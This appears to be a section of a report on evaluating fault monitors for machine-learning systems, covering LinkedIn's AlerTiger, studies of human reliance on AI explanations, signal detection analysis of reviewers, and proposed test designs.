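Running the same scenarios with and without the monitor avoids some of these problems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that do this and count both the accidents avoided and the unnecessary interventions. Solving the problem of unrealistic faults still requires records from working systems.

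### Evidence from live systems

Such records are scarce. Of the 78 approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, nine have a live evaluation, 24 have an offline or controlled one, and 45 have no formal evaluation. Of the sources for those 45, 42 come from outside the academic literature, and most are websites for monitoring tools. One vendor cites more than 4,000 teams as users, but that doesn't show that the tool finds faults. Even the live evaluations test only part of a production system, since no source covers every layer.

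Perhaps the most informative of the nine is an evaluation at LinkedIn by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AlerTiger*. The company had used the monitor on most of its production models for over a year. It works in four steps:

1. Each day, calculate statistics for every model's features and output scores. One of these is coverage, the share of values that are neither missing nor a default such as zero.
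2. Predict each statistic from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week, with an upper and a lower bound. The prediction ignores the latest three days, so that a fault that has just begun does not quickly become the new normal.
3. Flag a value if it falls outside the bounds and a second part of the neural network gives it at least a 20% chance of being abnormal.
4. Filter the results and send the model's owners one report.

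The coverage statistic would have caught the lender's false zeros. The filters might have delayed the alarm, because they normally remove anything that lasts less than two days or affects a model with under 3% of a product's traffic. The two-day rule avoids alarms about brief faults that other teams are already fixing, but here it would have let the lender make bad loans for an extra day.

Xu and colleagues evaluated the monitor on data from more than 1,000 models, with the filters off. They counted a fault only if the model's owners had found its behaviour concerning or had acted to investigate or fix it. There were 18 faults, and 0.14% of days were abnormal. In their artificial test data, the share was 4.2%, 30 times as high.

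| Method | Alarms that were real | Faults caught | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlerTiger | 47% | 100% | 35 minutes |
| Prophet, a standard forecasting tool | 44% | 100% | 14 hours |
| ARIMA, an older statistical method | 45% | 94% | 1 hour 28 minutes |

The figures work out to about 38 alarms, 20 of them false. That is a good result for faults this rare, and it shows that a low base rate doesn't have to overwhelm engineers with false alarms. The advantage over simpler methods is mostly speed, since ARIMA missed only one of the 18 faults.

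With 18 faults, a perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 82%. The list of faults also depends on what the owners noticed, so it can omit silent failures that neither they nor the monitor detected. An alarm on any day of a fault counted as a catch, so the score does not measure how quickly the monitor responded.

A poster by Xu and colleagues describes two faults that the monitor found. In the first, features went missing during a change to the user interface, and a model's performance fell. Retraining the model on the new data format improved business results. In the second, some features of a newly launched model had the same value for every input. After the team fixed this, the model produced the gains they had expected.

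The poster does not give the size of either gain, and the evaluation does not compare these models with similar ones that had no monitor. LinkedIn could make that comparison by delaying the alerts for a random share of its low-risk models and measuring how much longer their faults last.

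## Testing monitors in tasks shared by people and machines

Most alarms at a prediction service go to a person, who has to decide whether something is wrong and, if so, find it. Even with an accurate monitor, that person may dismiss a real alarm or believe a false one. *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations* therefore argues for evaluating monitors on tasks that a person and a machine share and that require explanations to succeed.

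### Tasks that need an explanation

Gilpin's thesis proposes three kinds of task but doesn't carry them out:

- Debugging by dialogue. A program and a person exchange explanations until they identify the root cause of an error.
- Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players can see one another's cards but not their own. They must play cards in a set order, and can exchange information only in a fixed form.
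- Hard driving scenarios. In one, a large truck blocks the view of a crosswalk. A human driver can imagine a pedestrian hidden behind it, and the car would have to do the same.

The dialogue most closely resembles a monitor's real work. At the lender with the false zeros, the program might report that the share of zeros has jumped. The engineer asks whether the bureau's file also contains zeros, learns that it doesn't, and then examines the nightly job.

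Hanabi tests communication, but a hint only supplies a fact that the other player can't see. A monitor's explanation has to connect evidence to a cause, and a system could be good at giving hints but bad at explaining causes. The driving scenario mainly tests foresight, since a car could slow down beside the truck without explaining anything. A test of the explanation would require someone to act on it, for example by deciding whether to override the slowdown.

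A test is also too easy in one respect if people can't complete the task without the explanation, because almost any informative explanation will then look useful. Engineers at work can read the logs instead, so a company needs to know whether the explanation helps them more than the logs do.

### What ratings leave out

In a simpler study, Gilpin recruited 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. They rated 40 explanations from her reasonableness monitors on a scale from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half of the explanations were about a car's plans and half were about descriptions of scenes. In one explanation, the monitor rejected a description of a moving laptop because laptops can't move by themselves and nothing in the description could have moved it.

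The average rating was 3.94, and every explanation averaged above 3.5. But the participants didn't have to find a fault or make a decision, so the ratings can't show whether the explanations would have helped them do either. A convincing explanation is useful when the verdict is right, but it can also lead people to accept a wrong one. Few people would believe that a hamburger is an animal, but an explanation with a less obvious false premise might get a high rating.

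In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people do better with the explanations they prefer. Participants looked at photographs of meals with the help of a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, which is a proxy task (an artificial stand-in for the real one). In the other, 102 people had to decide for themselves whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given level, and 65 of them received explanations.

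| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred in the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although the lists made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

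Explanations helped overall. People made the right decision 74% of the time with them, 68% with the AI's answer alone and 46% with no AI. However, they would have done about as well by accepting the AI's answer every time.

The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay closer attention to the explanations. Another problem with requiring an explanation for success is that it also forces people to pay attention, whereas an engineer who is busy with other alarms may not.

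Explanations of software errors show a similar gap between ratings and results. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 people a short faulty program to repair. Each person saw either the standard error message or one of two versions rewritten by a language model. People rated the more concise rewrite as clearer and less demanding, but neither rewrite significantly improved the share of programs repaired, the time taken or the number of attempts. With about 35 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 15 percentage points in the share repaired, so it is better evidence against relying on ratings than against using explanations.

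### Explanations for wrong advice

A person can't benefit much from an AI that makes all the same mistakes and more. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test.

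On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words supporting the AI's answer were highlighted, people were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation, including those written by a person, significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

Explanations of the AI's preferred answer tended to help when the answer was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions, so the effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognize the AI's mistakes on that task unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less.

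This fits the view in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that an explanation's benefit depends largely on whether people can use it to verify the output. The lender's engineer can compare two tables to check the claim that zeros first appear after the nightly job. A claim that the model rated the applicants "low risk" sounds like a reason, but the engineer can't use it to check anything.

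Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average with the AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with *g* = −0.23. Explanations made no significant difference.

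The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

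A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI had a similar average gain over people alone (0.53), and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. However, in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

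The two findings about explanations may be compatible. If an AI is better at a task than the people it advises, an explanation that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their score, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

### Better detection or a lower threshold

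Suppose engineers judge whether batches of data are faulty, first with a plain alarm and then with an explanation. With the explanation, they report 90% of the faulty batches instead of 80%, but they also wrongly report 35% of the sound batches instead of 20%.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish faults from their willingness to report one. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures the ability, and the criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they need before reporting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

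*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of faulty cases that the person reports, and *F* is the share of sound cases that they report as faulty. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

| | Alarm only | Alarm with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty batches reported, *H* | 80% | 90% |
| Sound batches reported, *F* | 20% | 35% |
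| *z*(*H*) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.84 | −0.39 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.00 | −0.45 |

Sensitivity has stayed at about 1.7 while the criterion has fallen, so the engineers have become more willing to report a fault but no better at recognizing one. The company could probably have achieved the same result by telling them to report anything slightly suspicious.

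If 1% of 10,000 batches are faulty, the engineers catch 10 more faults but also wrongly report 1,485 more sound batches, or about 149 for each extra fault caught. That may still be worthwhile if missed faults do serious harm.

The calculation assumes that the evidence for faulty and sound cases follows bell curves of equal width. A tester can check this by asking for a confidence rating with each answer. Small tests can also produce a rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so ten faults reported out of ten become 10.5/11, or 95%.

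Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Compared with no AI, advice alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and advice with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

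The lower criterion wasn't necessarily harmful, because people without AI were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.2, and the advice moved them closer to neutral. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but a team might mistake such a shift for better judgement. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

People in one group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

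### Finding faults with help

Experiments on debugging come closer to Gilpin's proposed dialogue. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, asked 20 people to diagnose failed runs of a coding agent. Each person diagnosed one run with only the raw trace, one with the trace and an explanation from a general language model, and one with a structured report containing a diagram, a cause and suggested fixes.

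| | Raw trace | General explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause found by developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause found by other staff | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Developers' time | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Developers' confidence (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

These are large gains on a real diagnostic task. But every run had failed, so nobody had to reject a false alarm, and Joshi didn't plant any misleading explanations. Confidence rose with accuracy, and the experiment can't show whether a wrong report would also have raised it.

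*AgentStepper* (2026) tests an interactive debugger that lets people step through an agent's run and inspect its changes to the code. Participants with the debugger identified a planted bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those with ordinary logs. One bug stopped the agent's changes from taking effect even though the agent's tool reported success. The debugger revealed this by showing the actual changes.

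The groups were small. For each bug, three of the five people with the debugger succeeded, compared with one of the six without it. If the debugger had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in five. The two groups had similar median scores, 67% and 64%, on questions about what another agent had done.

Wrong explanations are common enough that testing a monitor with only correct ones leaves out an important risk. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), experts checked 1,756 explanations that language models wrote for program repairs and judged 69.3% incorrect. The share would differ for other models and tasks.

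Evaluations of tools for on-call engineers often rely on the engineers' opinions. *ARGUS* (2026) reports interviews with six engineers about how useful its diagnoses were. *KRCA* (2026) describes a tool at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 incidents. Users gave the tool a high satisfaction score, but the score doesn't show how often they followed a wrong diagnosis in the other 18%.

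### Designing the test

The lender could test its monitor by giving engineers copies of nightly batches and asking them to decide whether to release or hold each one, and to name the faulty step if they hold it. It would randomly assign each engineer to one of three conditions: no monitor, an alarm only, or an alarm with an explanation. Engineers would stay in one condition, because seeing an explanation of one fault may help them recognize the next.

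A fourth group could receive the alarm and its supporting charts but no written explanation. If this group does as well as the group with explanations, the benefit comes from the extra evidence rather than the explanation.

The mix of cases matters as much as the groups. The table shows a possible mix for 1,000 batches, 1% of them faulty. The monitor catches nine of the ten faults, and about half of its alarms are real, as at LinkedIn.

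| Batches | Faulty? | Alarm? | Explanation | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Correct cause | Hold, and name the same step |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Wrong cause | Hold, and name a different step |
| 1 | Yes | No | None | Hold |
| 10 | No | Yes | Plausible but wrong | Release |
| 980 | No | No | None | Release |

The lender should then measure four things:

- Detection: the share of faulty and of sound batches held, converted into sensitivity and criterion.
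- Location: the share of faults for which the engineer names the right step, counted separately for correct and wrong explanations.
- Time: the time to a correct diagnosis. Faults that nobody diagnoses should count as the full time limit, because leaving them out would flatter a group that solves only the easy ones.
- Reliance: how often engineers follow the monitor when it is right and when it is wrong.

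*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses reliance as a detection task in which the person has to distinguish correct advice from incorrect. Accepting more of the monitor's advice improves the results if the monitor is more accurate than the engineer, but can make them worse if the engineer is more accurate.

The lender also needs a comparison without people. Holding every batch that sets off an alarm would catch nine of the ten faults and delay ten sound batches. If engineers who are given explanations do worse than that, the lender would be better off holding those batches automatically and asking engineers only to find the cause.

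Testing a monitor at a realistic fault rate takes many hours of work. If one batch in 100 has a fault and each batch takes two minutes to check, one person would need 33 hours to check 1,000 batches and would see only ten faults. If 100 engineers per group each checked 100 batches with one fault among them, the test would include 100 faults per group, barely enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 90%. Few companies can spare so many engineers, so most tests will use more frequent faults.

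Researchers can also plant faults in driving experiments. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving simulator in which the automation fails to detect a motorcyclist during an overtaking manoeuvre. The car will hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervenes. Between trials, the researchers changed the positions of the vehicles and of the motorcyclist in danger, which makes the failure harder to anticipate. The experiment would test a monitor if some drivers received an alarm and others received an alarm with an explanation, provided they had time to take in the explanation.

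### When faults are rare

Raising the fault rate in a test saves time but can make people look more attentive than they are at work. According to the research summarized in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people watching for a signal detect it less reliably as it becomes rarer and the watch goes on. They also check automated systems less as those systems become more reliable. The operator in the Uber crash, who was looking at her phone, is an extreme case of failing to watch.

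Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes her argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, and erodes the skill they need for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same argument about people who oversee AI agents.

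Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested such oversight with 36 programmers and a coding agent. Each programmer completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functionality.

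The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A passed check seems to have reassured them, and a monitor that raises no alert may have the same effect.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind, far more than in most real work, so people could well be less attentive at work.

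A fall in detection isn't always a lapse of attention, however. When faults are rare, it makes sense to require more evidence before reporting one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold, which in simplified form is

β = (share of sound cases / share of faulty cases) × (cost of a false report / cost of a miss)

A person should report a fault when the evidence is at least β times as likely in a faulty case as in a sound one. For the bell curves above, the matching criterion is *c* = ln(β) / *d*′.

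If 1% of batches are faulty and missing a fault does as much harm as a false report, β is 99. An engineer with a sensitivity of 1.68 should then report only about 3% of the faults, because additional reports would mostly be false. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false report, β is about 2, and the engineer should report 67% of the faults and 11% of the sound batches.

Signal detection analysis can therefore help distinguish caution from inattention. If only the criterion rises when faults become rarer, the engineers have become more cautious about reporting faults, and the lender can change this by explaining how much a missed fault costs. If sensitivity falls, the engineers have become worse at telling faulty batches from sound ones, and explaining the cost may not help.

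The lender could also measure attention during ordinary work by occasionally inserting a faulty batch into the queue and removing it before it affects any customer. Some of these batches should contain faults that the monitor doesn't catch. Alarms reduce the need for constant watching for faults the monitor catches, but they may make people less likely to notice the ones it misses.

### Explanations for other machines

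Gilpin argues that explanations in a self-driving car are for the machine, which uses them as evidence to reconcile errors between its parts. In the Uber crash, the software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to read an explanation. A study of how people respond to such explanations would not show whether the explanations help the car brake.

The explanations still need a test, but an engineer could apply the three conditions to the machine by running the same simulated scenarios with no monitors, with monitors that send only a verdict of "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and with monitors that also send their reasons. If the explanation synthesizer chooses equally well with only the verdicts, the reasons don't improve its decisions. The engineer could also send it reasons from a different scenario to see whether they mislead it. Gilpin's experiment compared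 different ways of settling conflicts between monitors, so it didn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

People may also read the same explanations later. Gilpin wants engineers to use them for debugging, insurers and the police to be able to trust them, and opponents to be able to challenge them in legal proceedings. Tests for these uses have to include people. Researchers could simulate crashes with known causes and give investigators the logs, some with a correct explanation, some with a wrong one and some with none. The researchers could then count how often the investigators identify the true cause, and how often a wrong explanation leads them to blame the driver for the car's error.
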